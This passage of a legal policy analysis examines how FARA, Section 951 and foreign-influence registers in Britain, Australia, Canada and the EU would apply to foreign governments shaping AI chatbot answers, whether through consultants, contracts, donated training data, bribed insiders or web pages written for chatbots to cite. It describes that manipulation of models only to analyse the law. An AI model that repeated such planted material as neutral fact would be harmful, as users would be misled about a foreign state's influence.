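In *DOJ Tightens FARA Enforcement*, Cohen, Petersen and Burbage group the activities FARA covers into four kinds. One, representing a foreign principal before US officials or agencies, doesn't include approaching an AI developer, because a developer is neither. Acting as public-relations counsel fits much better, because its definition doesn't specify whom the counsel has to talk to. For example, a consultant who argues with a developer over how a chatbot describes a war his client is fighting is doing public relations for that client.

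The firm might also be carrying out political activities, which FARA defines partly as attempts to influence "any section of the public within the United States." It is unclear whether a company's staff can be a section of the public. They are members of the public, and the word "any" suggests that the group can be small. But if two engineers are enough, the phrase would exclude almost no business meetings about a foreign government's interests.

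The firm's aims usually make this question unnecessary. A ministry that wants a model to answer differently cares what users read, and many of those users are in the United States. The firm tries to persuade the engineers in order to influence those users.

Whether a developer's employees count as a section of the public matters more when the request concerns only users abroad. Suppose a Washington firm asks a developer to soften its model's Arabic answers for users in one Gulf state. The only Americans the firm tries to influence are the developer's employees. If they don't count, the Justice Department would have to rely on the public-relations category, or argue that Arabic speakers in the United States would get the new answers too.

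In existing filings, registrants don't limit "political activities" to contacts with officials. Prosek Partners is a New York communications firm whose clients include the sovereign wealth funds of Saudi Arabia and Qatar. In its supplemental statement of August 2026, it answered "yes" to the question about political activity, although it reported only communications support and media outreach and no engagement with US officials. The first contact it listed was a phone call to someone at Forbes about moderating at a conference in Miami.

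This is useful evidence of how registrants interpret the law, though a careful firm may report more than it has to. The evidence also concerns journalists, who pass on what they hear to the public. Developers' employees have a similar role when they decide how a model answers, but no court has tested the comparison.

Another filing comes closer to describing contact with AI developers. Rational 360, a Washington firm that represents Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, received about $871,000 in the six months to February 2025. According to its supplemental statement of April 2025, it advised the fund on strategies for engaging with company representatives and others in several sectors, including semiconductors and technology. It also emailed reporters at Axios, TechCrunch, CNBC and other outlets about a partnership to create an AI hub in Saudi Arabia.

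FARA filings can therefore reveal that a firm is helping a foreign government approach technology companies, but they may not reveal much more. Rational 360 named the reporters it emailed, but in its summary of the advice it didn't name any technology companies or state what the fund wanted from them.

If a firm registered for developer contacts and treated them as political activities, the form would require a date, a name, a method and a purpose for each one. The public would then learn more than it does now. The purpose column could still be uninformative, since Rational 360 used the same short phrase for email after email. An entry such as "Discussed model accuracy" might describe a correction to a misspelled name or a campaign to remove the word "occupied" from every answer about a territory.

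A registered agent also doesn't always have to tell the developer whom it represents. FARA requires agents to say that they are registered when they give materials to federal officials or ask them for certain information, but it has no equivalent rule for companies. An agent must label a briefing paper it emails to a developer, but it can make the same points in person without naming the client. The developer would then have to look the agent up to find out who the client is.

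Governments might try to avoid registration by working through a law firm. As Cohen and colleagues explain, FARA exempts lawyers who represent foreign clients before American courts and agencies, but the exemption generally doesn't cover public relations or lobbying. A lawyer who asks a developer to make its model's answers more favorable to a foreign government probably can't use the exemption. A letter that threatens a defamation suit is harder to classify, because it may be the first step toward a lawsuit.

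### Governments as customers and investors

Governments also buy AI systems and invest in AI developers, which gives these governments more influence than a consultant has. The best-documented case involves the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, reported that OpenAI was working with G42, an Emirati AI company, on a version of ChatGPT adapted to the UAE's language, political outlook and speech restrictions. OpenAI officials told him that the version was for the UAE government's use, but said less about its politics. A single unnamed person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project "a political line consistent with the monarchy’s".

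OpenAI can change how a chatbot discusses a ruling family without training a new model, by using the same further training that improves the chatbot's local dialect.

On the day the article appeared, OpenAI published its own account of such projects, *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026). OpenAI said governments had told it that they wanted to build AI systems with the company, not only get translations of existing ones. It gave the example of a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that uses the local curriculum. Localization could affect language or tone, OpenAI wrote, but it "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented." If a country's law required ChatGPT to omit something, the answer would include a notice of what type of information was missing and why.

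These promises would rule out a chatbot that quietly repeats a monarchy's political line, but OpenAI made them for products it provides "directly to consumers like ChatGPT", and the UAE version is for a government. A separate set of limits applies to every deployment and forbids uses such as mass surveillance, persecution and large-scale manipulation. It's less clear that those limits would forbid a chatbot for civil servants that leaves out criticism of the royal family. OpenAI could settle this by saying whether its commitment on facts covers government versions. Since publishing the promises, it has also reorganized the Model Spec, the public rules they rely on.

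Albergotti doubts that governments will control chatbots as easily as they controlled social media, because models are unpredictable, people can trick them into breaking their restrictions, and anyone can run an open model on a private computer. These are good reasons to think a total ban on a subject would fail, but an official chatbot can still shape what most users read even if a few get around its restrictions.

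US law requires almost no disclosure of this kind of deal. The UAE's representatives can negotiate for themselves, and the Lobbying Disclosure Act doesn't cover the talks. However, the developer itself might become a foreign agent. In 2020, Attorney General William Barr warned companies that working on behalf of a foreign government "could implicate the Foreign Agents Registration Act", according to the law firm Wiley's *Attorney General Warns US Tech and Media Companies*.

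A developer that adapts a chatbot for civil servants in Abu Dhabi probably doesn't have to register, because it isn't trying to influence the American public. Suppose the customer also asked for friendlier answers about the UAE in the American version, and the developer agreed in order to keep the contract. The developer would then be publishing material in the United States at a foreign government's request, which comes close to FARA's definition of a publicity agent. It would argue that it was acting for itself, as any seller does when it tries to please a customer. The commercial exemption might not help, because it covers only nonpolitical work.

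Albergotti reports that MGX, an investment company backed by G42, bought shares in OpenAI in October 2025 in a sale that valued the company at $500 billion. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was seeking another $50 billion when the article appeared. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. One government can therefore be both a customer and an investor, though none of this shows that the investment bought any influence over the model.

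The LDA requires limited disclosure of foreign owners. The U.S. Senate's *LD-2 Disclosure Form* (2026), which lobbyists file each quarter, has a section for foreign entities and their percentage of ownership in the client. The Act generally requires this only for owners of at least 20%, or for foreign entities that largely direct or finance the client's activities. At a valuation of $500 billion, a 20% stake in OpenAI would cost $100 billion. A foreign investor with a much smaller stake can have access to the company without appearing on the form.

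### What developers publish voluntarily

OpenAI's promise to mark omissions in the answer itself has one advantage over a FARA filing. Users see the notice when they read the answer, without having to find a register or scroll to the bottom of a web page. OpenAI also promises to identify any information it adds.

The promise covers only changes that OpenAI makes, so users would learn nothing about requests it refused, even though those requests also show which governments are trying to shape answers and on what subjects. The promise also doesn't require OpenAI to say which official made a request or whether it came with a contract. OpenAI might not disclose a change in tone, because it treats tone as an acceptable part of localization.

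OpenAI and Anthropic both publish figures on government requests for user data, a practice that search and social media companies established years ago. Those figures don't cover requests to change how a model answers. A developer could report these requests as a separate category, including those it refused, without waiting for legislation. Mandatory reporting raises harder questions about confidentiality and free speech.

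### Suppliers of data

A foreign government ministry may help a developer by giving it an archive in a language with little available text. If the ministry's own officials hand over the files, neither FARA nor the LDA requires anyone to disclose the gift.

The position changes if the ministry uses an American contractor. A contractor who assembles speeches, histories and news articles for developers on the ministry's behalf is probably an information-service employee under FARA. The commercial exemption might cover a neutral dictionary, but it is much less likely to cover an archive whose contents the ministry chose to promote its account of a civil war.

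The contractor would have to register and might also have to file the archive. A developer might never show anyone the files, but would use them to train a model whose answers reach the public. It's uncertain whether that counts as circulation under the filing rule. The Justice Department's website also isn't designed for a collection of ten million documents. A sample and a description of how the agent chose the material would be easier to read than the full archive.

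Many suppliers will fall outside the law. A data broker that copies state media from the web and sells it to developers isn't acting at the state's request, even though a model trained on it may learn what the state would have wanted. A foreign news agency can also license its archive directly to a developer. The deal may be an ordinary sale, a way to get the agency's reporting into a model, or both.

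A developer normally pays for text it needs, so an agency that offers its archive free, or pays the developer to take it, presumably wants something else in return. FARA doesn't require the developer to record who paid, if anyone.

### Employees who secretly work for a foreign government

A foreign government could also recruit someone inside the company. The main law here is Section 951, which carries a sentence of up to ten years. In the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Abouammo* (2024), the court lists three elements:

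- A person acts in the United States.
- The person acts at the direction or under the control of a foreign government or official.
- The person fails to notify the Attorney General first.

Under Section 951, an act doesn't need to have a political purpose or influence anybody. The court described the section as a "catch-all" for conduct on behalf of a foreign government. It would cover an engineer who secretly rewrites a chatbot's instructions for a foreign intelligence service, as well as one who only copies files for that service.

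In another respect, Section 951 is narrower than FARA because it requires a person to agree to operate under a foreign government's direction or control, while under FARA a foreign principal's request can be enough. Section 951 wouldn't apply to an employee who favors a foreign government and tilts a model's answers on his own initiative. If an embassy asks him to do it as a favor, FARA might apply even if the embassy doesn't direct him.

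The closest precedent involves Twitter, which hired Ahmad Abouammo in 2013 to manage its relations with prominent users in the Middle East and North Africa. In 2014 he met Bader Binasaker, a close adviser to Mohammed bin Salman, who is now Saudi Arabia's crown prince. At a meeting in London that December, Binasaker gave him a luxury watch, which Abouammo later offered for sale at $42,000. Binasaker then emailed him a file on @mujtahidd, an anonymous account that accused the Saudi royal family of corruption.

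Over the following weeks, Abouammo repeatedly used an internal tool to look up private details of the account, including its owner's email address and phone number. In February 2015, Binasaker wired $100,000 to a Lebanese bank account that Abouammo had recently opened in his father's name. Two more $100,000 payments followed after he left Twitter that May.

Prosecutors never recovered the encrypted messages in which they believed Abouammo had passed on the information. They relied on the timing of the payments and on Twitter's records of what he had looked up. In 2022 a jury convicted him of acting as a foreign agent, fraud, money laundering and falsifying a document, and acquitted him of five other fraud counts. The judge sentenced him to three and a half years in prison.

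The fraud charges were important because a bribed employee also cheats his employer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Twitter employee found guilty* lists maximum sentences of ten years for the foreign-agent count and 20 years for each of the others. An AI company's employee who takes money to change a model could face similar fraud charges even if prosecutors can't prove that a government directed him.

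On appeal, Abouammo argued that Binasaker held no government post and so wasn't a foreign "official". The Ninth Circuit found that this didn't matter, because a jury could conclude that Abouammo had acted for the Saudi government through Binasaker. It added that a visa application had described Binasaker as a "foreign official/employee". Binasaker also ran a charitable foundation, so under this reasoning Section 951 may still apply to an engineer whom a government approaches through a foundation or a well-connected friend.

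Abouammo's foreign-agent conviction stands. On June 11, 2026, the Supreme Court unanimously overturned only his conviction for falsifying a document, as Raymond (2026) reports in *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee’s obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case*. Prosecutors had tried him in San Francisco for a fake invoice he created at home in Seattle, and the Court held that the trial should have taken place where he made the document.

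In *Abouammo v. United States* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court returned the case to the Ninth Circuit, which had thrown out Abouammo's sentence in 2024 and ordered a new one. Abouammo left prison in June 2025, while his appeal was pending.

The case is a good guide to the law but a less reliable one to the evidence prosecutors would have against an AI company's employee. Abouammo's job gave him little reason to open a dissident's private details, so each logged visit looked suspicious. AI engineers, however, routinely change training examples and instructions. An engineer who slightly favors a government when choosing examples may leave a complete record that looks like ordinary work, and the company may not notice the effect on the model for months.

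Section 951 also has an exception for anyone "engaged in a legal commercial transaction." An American consultant with an open contract to test Arabic answers for a foreign ministry could probably rely on it, although he might still have to register under FARA. The exception doesn't cover agents working under the direction or control of Cuba, or of any other country that the president has formally named as a threat for this purpose. It also wouldn't protect an employee who takes bribes.

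After leaving Twitter, Abouammo set up a consultancy that introduced Saudi contacts to Twitter's staff and followed up on the contacts' requests. He told the FBI that one of the $100,000 payments was for this kind of work and tried to prove it with the fake invoice. The commercial exception would have been a stronger defense if the consultancy had been his only connection with Binasaker.

Someone who complies with Section 951 notifies the Attorney General, who sends a copy of the notice to the Secretary of State, but the statute doesn't require either of them to publish it. Registering under FARA also satisfies the notice requirement, as the law firm Saul Ewing points out, and puts the relationship on the public record. A secret agent inside an AI company will neither notify the Attorney General nor register, so Section 951 is mostly useful for prosecuting agents after they are caught.

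## How registers in Britain, Australia, Canada and the European Union would treat the same conduct

Australia also opened a public register of foreign influence in 2018, as did Britain in 2025 and Canada in August 2026. The European Union is negotiating a law that would require its members to set up their own. These laws mostly cover attempts to influence the politics of the country that keeps the register, while FARA covers publicity about a foreign government's own policies and interests, a difference that matters a lot for chatbots. In other ways they are broader than FARA. People in Britain have to register almost anything they do there on orders from Russia or Iran, and Canada's rules can cover a private meeting with an AI company.

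This section moves the test cases to these jurisdictions. In case A, a foreign government pays a firm in London or Toronto to publish pages for chatbots. Case B is still a network run from abroad with no agent in the country. In case C, a foreign government or its consultant approaches an AI developer with local staff.

### Britain's political tier

Britain's Foreign Influence Registration Scheme took effect on July 1, 2025, and has two tiers. The political influence tier applies to every foreign government except Ireland's. Under the Home Office's *Guidance on the Foreign Influence Registration Scheme* (2025), a person must register if a foreign power directs them, through a formal or informal arrangement, to carry out "political influence activities" in the UK, unless an exemption applies.

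In Britain, a direction is an instruction that the person is obliged to follow. A request also counts if it comes with a threat or a reward, such as a fee, a paid trip or an academic honor. Under FARA, a request alone can be enough. An unpaid blogger who writes ten pages for an embassy because an official asked, without a threat or reward, may therefore be an agent under FARA but probably has nothing to register in Britain.

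"Foreign power" is also narrower than FARA's "foreign principal". It covers governments, their agencies and governing parties, but not private companies or opposition parties. A company doesn't become a foreign power just because a state owns it.

The activity has to be one of three kinds:

- contact with a minister, legislator or senior official
- a communication to the public
- the provision of money, goods or services to someone in the UK

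One of its purposes must also be to influence a British election or referendum, a government decision, a political party's proceedings or a legislator.

A web page is a public communication, and a page on a foreign site counts if it clearly targets a British audience. But a public communication is exempt if readers can tell with reasonable clarity that a foreign power directed it. The Home Office gives the example of a foreign environment ministry that hires a lobbying firm to write articles in favor of a new British policy. The firm must register unless the articles mention the ministry.

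Britain's registration exemption for labeled material makes sense for a newspaper, because someone who reads a labeled article already knows the most important thing they could learn from the register. It works badly for chatbots, which often drop the label. A London firm could copy the footer from Clock Tower X's sites, skip registration and leave no public record of its contract. A labeled British campaign might never produce filings like those that allowed journalists, and then ChatGPT, to warn people about the Hanover Institute.

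The guidance doesn't cover whether a footer makes the source "reasonably clear" when the publisher expects most readers to see the text somewhere else. The Home Office could fix this by stating that the source must be clear to the audience the publisher is trying to reach, including people who will only see a chatbot's answer.

Britain's register exempts news publishers even when a foreign government tells them what to publish. In the Home Office's example, a government directs a publisher to run an opinion article criticizing British spending on overseas aid, hoping the money will go to a different country. A foreign government that wanted to reach British chatbot users could therefore pay an established news site for an article, and neither would have to register. An anonymous site posing as a local newspaper wouldn't qualify, because an exempt publisher must have a complaints procedure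 and a code of standards, and must publish the name and address of whoever controls it. FARA is stricter, because its exclusion for news organizations doesn't cover outlets that a foreign principal directs or finances.

Registrants also have 28 days from the date of the arrangement to file, and they can start work in the meantime. The Hanover Institute published 124 reports in nine days, so a similar campaign in Britain could finish, and its pages could appear in chatbots' answers, before anyone had to file.

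British law handles middlemen better than FARA does. Whoever makes the arrangement with the foreign power has to register, even if somebody else does the work. If a ministry hired Havas to run an unlabeled political campaign in Britain through five local firms, Havas would have to register. In the United States, the contractors filed and Havas's German company didn't. The local firms in Britain would commit an offense if they kept working when they knew, or ought to have known, that Havas hadn't registered the arrangement. The maximum sentence under this tier is two years in prison.

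### Britain's enhanced tier for Russia and Iran

The second tier applies only to governments and state-controlled bodies that ministers have named in order to protect the UK's safety or interests. According to *Foreign Influence Registration Scheme* (2025), the British government's main page on the scheme, all of these are from Russia or Iran, and none are from China.

For the named countries, the duty to register does not depend on a political purpose. In its companion guide to this tier, also titled *Guidance on the Foreign Influence Registration Scheme* (2025), the Home Office says the duty covers "all activities in the UK" by default, including research and commerce. People must register within ten days and before they start work. News publishers are not exempt, and labelling the material does not remove the duty. A London firm that writes pages for chatbots on orders from Iran's foreign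 ministry has to register even if the pages cover a non-political subject such as carpets. The *FIRS general factsheet* gives the maximum sentence as five years.

This tier also applies to case B, at least on paper. The Home Office counts a social media post aimed at people in the UK as activity there even if the author is overseas, and a Pravda page aimed at British readers is hard to distinguish from such a post. Contractors who run these pages at the Russian state's direction would have to register. Russian officials are normally exempt unless they hide who they are, according to the registration site, *Register if a foreign power is directing you to carry out activities*. An official who runs an anonymous "news" site arguably loses this exemption.

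Nobody in Moscow will register, but the duty becomes useful if the network has a helper in Britain, such as a freelance editor. Prosecutors could then charge the helper with doing unregistered work for Russia, without having to show that any of the pages was false or political.

Most registrations under the enhanced tier are secret, because the government publishes only those that relate to political influence. Suppose Iran paid a consultant to ask Google DeepMind, which is based in London, to change how its model describes Iranian history. The consultant would have to tell the Home Office, but the model's users would not see the registration. Notices under Section 951 in the United States also inform the government but not the public.

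The public register had only 11 entries on March 5, 2026, eight months after the scheme began, according to *Foreign Influence Registration Scheme* (Jarvis, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament. The exception for labeled communications may partly explain why there were so few. Noncompliance may also be a reason, but the government has said very little about it. In January Jarvis refused to give a "running commentary" on breaches. When an MP asked about prosecutions in April, Jarvis said that the first annual report, due as soon as practicable after June 30, would give the number of people charged and convicted. In June Jarvis said that the government refers suspected crimes to the police where appropriate, but again gave no figures.

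The UK Parliament's *Foreign Influence Registration Scheme* (2026) includes a March exchange in which an MP asked whether Iran was missing from the public register because no one had registered political work for it or because the government had withheld the entries. The minister wouldn't say. Some secrecy is reasonable, since publication could endanger registrants or their families, but people reading the register can't tell why a country is missing.

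### Australia's test for communications

Australia's Foreign Influence Transparency Scheme covers people who act for a foreign principal. A foreign principal is a foreign government or political party, or an entity or individual related to one (Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security, 2024). A private foreign company without such ties is outside the scheme. The agent's work must also be "for the purpose of political or governmental influence" (Department of Finance, *Foreign Influence Transparency Scheme regulatory functions*).

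Under the 2018 Act that created the scheme, "communications activity" includes distributing material to the public and producing material for others to distribute. This would cover a specialist who drafts pages in a style that chatbots tend to cite, even if the foreign ministry uploads them. It would probably also cover someone who writes text for a developer to train on, if the writer intends it to reach the public through the model's answers.

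The purpose test again excludes much of this work. Influencing politics must be at least a substantial purpose of the activity, and the Act covers federal politics, such as national elections, federal ministers' decisions and proceedings in Parliament. Pages that favor a candidate for the Australian Senate would count, but pages that defend a foreign army's conduct would count only if the publisher was also trying to influence something like Australia's arms exports or Parliament's vote on a sanctions bill.

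The Act has exemptions for diplomats, lawyers and news media, among others. SBS's *Foreign influence list registrations flop* reports that breaches can lead to up to five years in prison, and that only nine people and organizations had registered when the first grace period ended in March 2019. One was Brendan Nelson, a former government minister who sat on the advisory board of Thales Australia, the local arm of a French defense company.

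In the *Committee comment* of its March 2024 report, the Australian parliamentary committee that reviewed the scheme concluded that it had "failed to achieve its intended purpose", despite placing a high burden on the people who complied with it. The committee named Russia and Iran among the countries that engage in malevolent influence, and India as a friendly country whose influence operations ought to be declared openly.

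The committee made 14 recommendations, which the Attorney-General's Department's *Government response to the Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security report* describes as focused on legislative reform. Senator Paterson (2025) complained in January 2025 that the government had promised reform the previous June but hadn't delivered it. As an opposition politician, he had an obvious interest in saying so, but the department was still using the 2018 Act in 2026. The department also reports slowly, publishing its *2024-2025 Annual Report on the Operation of the Foreign Influence Transparency Scheme* (2026) on February 10, more than seven months after the end of the period it covers.

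Australia does have one tool that would help with case B. The head of the Attorney-General's Department can issue a "transparency notice", which publicly declares that an organization is related to a foreign government. On April 30, 2026, the Attorney-General's Department issued a provisional notice about Pravfond, a Russian foundation that says it supports compatriots abroad, and made it final four weeks later. (Pravfond is a different body from the Pravda network.)

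A register depends on agents to come forward, which the operators of a covert network won't do. Australia can issue a transparency notice without their cooperation, needing only evidence and an official willing to sign it. If it issued one for the organization behind a network of sites, AI developers could rely on that government finding when deciding how to treat the network's pages. But the notice would not identify the sites, so someone would still have to establish which ones the organization runs.

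### Canada's new registry

Canada's law is the easiest of the four to apply to chatbots. The *Foreign Influence Transparency and Accountability Act* covers anyone who agrees to carry out certain activities "under the direction of or in association with a foreign principal" in relation to a political or governmental process in Canada. These activities include communicating with public officials, spreading information, and providing money, services or the use of a facility.

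Canada's phrase "in association with" is looser than Britain's "direction", and its limits aren't obvious. The commissioner who runs the scheme gives some guidance in the Government of Canada's *Interpretation bulletin*, which divides an arrangement into three elements, but such bulletins aren't binding.

The part of Canada's law about spreading information covers anyone "causing" it "to be communicated or disseminated by any means". Somebody who plants a page so that a chatbot will repeat it is causing the chatbot to disseminate the information, so the argument that pages written for chatbots influence only crawlers would probably fail there.

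Foreign principals include entities that a foreign state controls and anyone acting on a foreign state's behalf, according to *The Foreign Influence Transparency and Accountability Act*, a summary by the law firm McLennan Ross. A contractor couldn't avoid the law by pointing out that its client was an advertising agency such as Havas, because an agency acting for a foreign government is also a foreign principal.

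Canada's implementing rules, the *Foreign Influence Transparency and Accountability Regulations* (Canada Gazette, 2026), require a registrant to file details including the foreign principal's stated objective, the political process concerned and the means of communication. The registrant must list every platform and username for social media, and the names of any electronic publications.

That is close to the list of web domains that AI developers would need, which the US Justice Department doesn't publish. The regulations require a publication's name but not its address, a strange omission given that they do require addresses for forums and groups on social media.

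In other respects Canada discloses less than the United States. Its regulations don't require registrants to file copies of what they publish. Registrants must report what they are paid, but the commissioner leaves the amount out of the public registry. Journalists could add up what Havas paid its American contractors on Israel's behalf because FARA filings include the figures, which Canada's public registry would have omitted.

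Registration is due within 14 days of an arrangement. The commissioner can impose fines of C$250 to C$1 million, depending partly on whether the violation was intentional and how much the violator can afford. McLennan Ross' *Registry of Foreign Influence Activities Now in Effect* explains that violators can also be prosecuted, though a person who took reasonable steps to comply has a defense.

Canada doesn't require governments acting within their official mandates to register, according to the Government of Canada's *Registration and compliance*. Canada gives the media less protection than Britain does. According to the same page, a published interview with a foreign principal may need to be registered. This could apply to quite ordinary journalism.

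The Government of Canada's *Registry of foreign influence activities* began taking registrations on August 4, 2026. On September 14 it had 11 entries from eight registrants, and none of the entries mentioned AI. The registrants included people the law was not mainly meant to expose, such as two honorary consuls and Charles Burton, who registered his work with Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese group that studies Chinese influence operations.

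The most relevant entry came from the Canada Files, a media outlet that registered an arrangement with the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. The entry identifies the political process at issue only as "Legislation. Municipal, provincial/territorial and federal," which covers practically everything a Canadian government does. This description is no more informative than Clock Tower X's "Activities consistent with the registration."

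It's too early to call this a failure, because people with older arrangements had until October 3 to register. The government expects a far larger number eventually. In its impact statement, it estimates that the regulations will affect 1,009 small businesses. Unpublished's *Estimated 2,500 undeclared foreign agents operate in Canada* (2026) reports a higher official estimate, which covers foreign agents of every kind. Dennis Molinaro, a former intelligence analyst, responded that a registry of that size matters only if it leads to enforcement, and doubted that the commissioner would have the capacity.

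### The European Union's draft directive

The European Union has no such register yet. In December 2023 the European Commission proposed a directive on lobbying for governments outside the Union. The European Parliament describes the proposal as a response to those governments' growing use of paid representation alongside ordinary diplomacy. Each member state would keep a register. According to BILL, a legislative tracker, registrants would disclose information including the country they work for, the policies they are targeting and the range their pay falls into. They would also keep their contracts and campaign materials on file. National authorities could fine those who broke the rules.

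The European Parliament adopted its position on the proposed directive on November 27, 2025, by 392 votes to 88 with 133 abstentions, and sent the text back to committee for negotiations with the member states (*Establishing harmonised requirements in the internal market on transparency of interest representation*, 2025). A week later, the Council of the EU was still gathering the governments' written comments on a compromise draft (*Proposal for a Directive on Transparency of Interest Representation*, 2025). BILL continued to list the measure as a proposal in June 2026. Even after adoption, each country would have to write the directive into its own law before anyone had to register.

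The directive concerns "interest representation", which the Commission's draft defines as activity meant to influence policy, legislation or public decisions in the Union. If a foreign government paid a Brussels agency to publish web pages against an EU tariff, the work would meet that definition, whether people or chatbots read the pages first. Pages by the same agency on the government's human rights record might not meet it. Parliament's version also excludes media, research and general foreign funding, according to the Balkan Civil Society Development Network's *Transparency without stigmatisation*.

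The network mainly worries that the law will reach too many people. It objects to vague terms such as "third-country sponsor" and warns that governments in the Western Balkans and Turkey, which have used transparency rules to stigmatize charities before, could cite the directive as European approval. Power (2025), in *European Parliament Approves Position on Foreign Interest Representation*, also asks whether the directive could harm civil society. Adding AI to the directive would make this harder to resolve, because from the outside a charity that publishes well-organized pages about a foreign country looks much like an influence campaign.

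### The three cases under each law

An official who openly approaches a developer would not normally have to register under any of these laws, so Case C in the table involves a hired consultant.

| Law | Deciding words | Case A: local firm paid by a government | Case B: network run from abroad | Case C: consultant approaches a developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, political tier | "reasonably clear" | Registers only if the pages are unlabeled and aimed at British politics | Same test for contractors, if the pages target the UK | A meeting isn't covered; a gift of data or services is, if aimed at British politics |
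| Britain, enhanced tier (Russia and Iran) | "all activities in the UK" | Registers, with or without a label | Contractors must register if the pages target the UK | Registers, but the entry is usually secret |
| Australia | "for the purpose of political or governmental influence" | Registers if the pages are aimed at federal politics | Unlikely to register, but a transparency notice could name the operator | Probably not covered, unless the consultant supplies text meant for the public |
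| Canada | "in relation to a political or governmental process" | Registers if the pages concern such a process | Covered on a broad reading, but hard to enforce | Registers if the request concerns such a process |
| EU, proposed | "interest representation" | Would register if the pages are aimed at policy | Hard to enforce without an agent in the EU | Covered only if aimed at policy |

Case A is simpler under FARA, which requires the firm to register whether or not it labels its pages or mentions an American decision on them.

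The requirement of a domestic political purpose leaves the biggest gap for pages aimed at chatbots. The Hanover Institute's question "Is Anti-Zionism Antisemitism?" and the claim that Russia had captured the village of Volnoye don't mention a vote, a minister or a bill. A reader who accepts the institute's answer or the claim may well think differently about arms sales or sanctions, and the sponsor may be counting on that. But the publisher can leave readers to draw the policy conclusion themselves, and the pages will look like reference material.

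Britain's wording helps prosecutors more than Australia's because political influence need only be one purpose of the conduct. Investigators would still have to prove that purpose, ideally with a contract or an email linking the pages to a particular decision. They wouldn't need such evidence under the enhanced tier, which covers Russia but not China, so a network working for China could avoid the duty to register by staying off politics, but one working for Russia could not.

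Britain's and Canada's registers cover more of local politics than the United States' does, since FARA may not cover a campaign about a purely state matter. Britain's political tier covers local elections. Canada's registry covers municipal and provincial politics, and its regulations count school board trustees as public office holders. If a foreign government paid a Canadian firm to build sites like those VisionHeight found, which recommended candidates in small races, the firm would have to register.

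Canada goes furthest beyond the United States in covering contacts with developers. Under FARA, it's unsettled whether an AI company's staff are a "section of the public", but Canada's regulations expressly list private organizations as possible targets of influence, and emails and in-person meetings as possible means. A consultant who asked a developer in Toronto, on a foreign ministry's behalf, to change its model's answers about a Canadian election would have to register. If the ministry only wanted the model to use a different name for a disputed island, the consultant probably wouldn't have to register, unless Canada was deciding its own policy on the island.

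Britain's register would not cover the consultant's meeting, because a developer's employee is neither an official nor the public. It might cover a gift, because the third kind of activity in the political tier is providing money, goods or services to someone in the UK. The Home Office gives the example of consultancy for a British business. If a ministry directs a contractor to give a London developer free training data, or free testing of its answers, the contractor is providing goods or services. The exception for labeled communications wouldn't apply to the gift, because it covers only communications to the public. But the ministry would have to be pursuing a British political aim, which is easier to imagine for a set of test questions about immigration policy than for an archive of folk tales.

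The developer could also be the one that has to register. If it accepted a foreign government's money to change what British users read about a referendum, it would have an arrangement with a foreign power that directed it to communicate with the public. It could avoid registering by making the government's role reasonably clear in each answer, and the British label exception would then work well for chatbot users.

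A Canadian entry about contact with an AI developer might still omit the developer's name, the most useful fact for readers deciding which chatbot to be careful with. Registrants have to name the officials they approach if there are five or fewer. For other targets, the regulations require only "the target", and give categories such as private organizations as examples. A consultant could plausibly write "a private technology company".

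## How FARA has been enforced

The US Justice Department has seldom prosecuted anyone under FARA. By FARA.us's count, prosecutors brought 19 criminal cases against 61 people and organizations during the Second World War and convicted 36. The largest case, in 1943, named the German-American Vocational League, a subsidiary and 27 members. From 1967 to 1987 prosecutors brought only two cases, and neither ended in a FARA conviction. They brought ten more between 1988 and 2018, four of them in 2018. In the 49 years before 2016, they brought about eight criminal cases in total.

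In 2016 the Justice Department's inspector general published an audit of FARA enforcement, which the House of Representatives had requested. According to a summary by the law firm Saul Ewing, the audit found that registrations had declined for decades, the department had no overall enforcement strategy, and its offices disagreed about what FARA was for. The auditors attributed the weak enforcement partly to the Lobbying Disclosure Act, registration fees, broad exemptions and the department's limited power to obtain documents. They made 14 recommendations, including creating a system to track cases and publishing advisory opinions.

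The audit coincided with intelligence reports of Russian interference in that year's election. Jenner & Block's *Bondi DOJ Pivots on Approach to National Security Enforcement* attributes the prosecutions that began in 2017 to both. The best-known defendant was Paul Manafort, Donald Trump's former campaign chairman, who pleaded guilty in 2018 over undisclosed work for Ukraine's government. Registrations also rose. According to FARA.us's *Origins and Purpose*, the number of registered firms had peaked in the late 1980s and dropped sharply in the mid-1990s, when many lobbyists switched to the Lobbying Disclosure Act.

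Registrations also increased slightly in 2025, although the department was bringing fewer criminal cases. Israel was among the countries named most often in new filings that year, but not in 2024. Firms may keep registering when enforcement slows because prosecutors have five years to bring charges, and a later administration could be stricter.

### What the department can do

King & Spalding's *Attorney General of the United States v. Wynn* explains that FARA provides two remedies. The Justice Department can prosecute, or it can ask a court for an injunction ordering someone to comply or to stop acting as an agent.

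To win a conviction, prosecutors must prove that a violation was willful. The law firm Saul Ewing takes this to mean that the defendant knew the law specifically prohibited the conduct. The jury instruction it cites from a 2019 trial requires only that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. Under either version, a freelance writer who has never heard of FARA commits no crime by failing to register. A firm that has already registered for one client will find it hard to plead ignorance about the next, and prosecutors used that fact against the consultant Samuel Patten in 2018.

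A willful failure to register carries up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. Leaving off a required label, or refusing to correct a deficient filing, carries up to six months in prison and a $5,000 fine. The department could therefore tell Clock Tower X to replace its description "Activities consistent with the registration" and charge the firm if it willfully refused.

Prosecutors have used the labeling offense at least once. Pierre Girgis, a US and Egyptian citizen, was charged under Section 951 for allegedly helping Egypt track opponents of its president. He instead pleaded guilty to distributing unlabeled material for the Egyptian government. Because this was a plea bargain in a more serious case, it is weak evidence that the Justice Department would prosecute a web publisher just for omitting a label.

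A closer precedent involves the consultants Douglas Watts and Barry Bennett. Bennett's firm had registered as an agent of Qatar, but the two men created an entity called Yemen Watch, which spent $773,000 on a campaign of social media posts, opinion articles and a documentary series to make Saudi Arabia look bad. They neither registered Yemen Watch nor mentioned it in the firm's filings. In January 2024 both signed agreements that let them avoid trial. Bennett agreed to pay $100,000 and correct the filings, and Watts to pay $25,000. A registered firm that left one of its chatbot-oriented websites out of its filings would be in much the same position.

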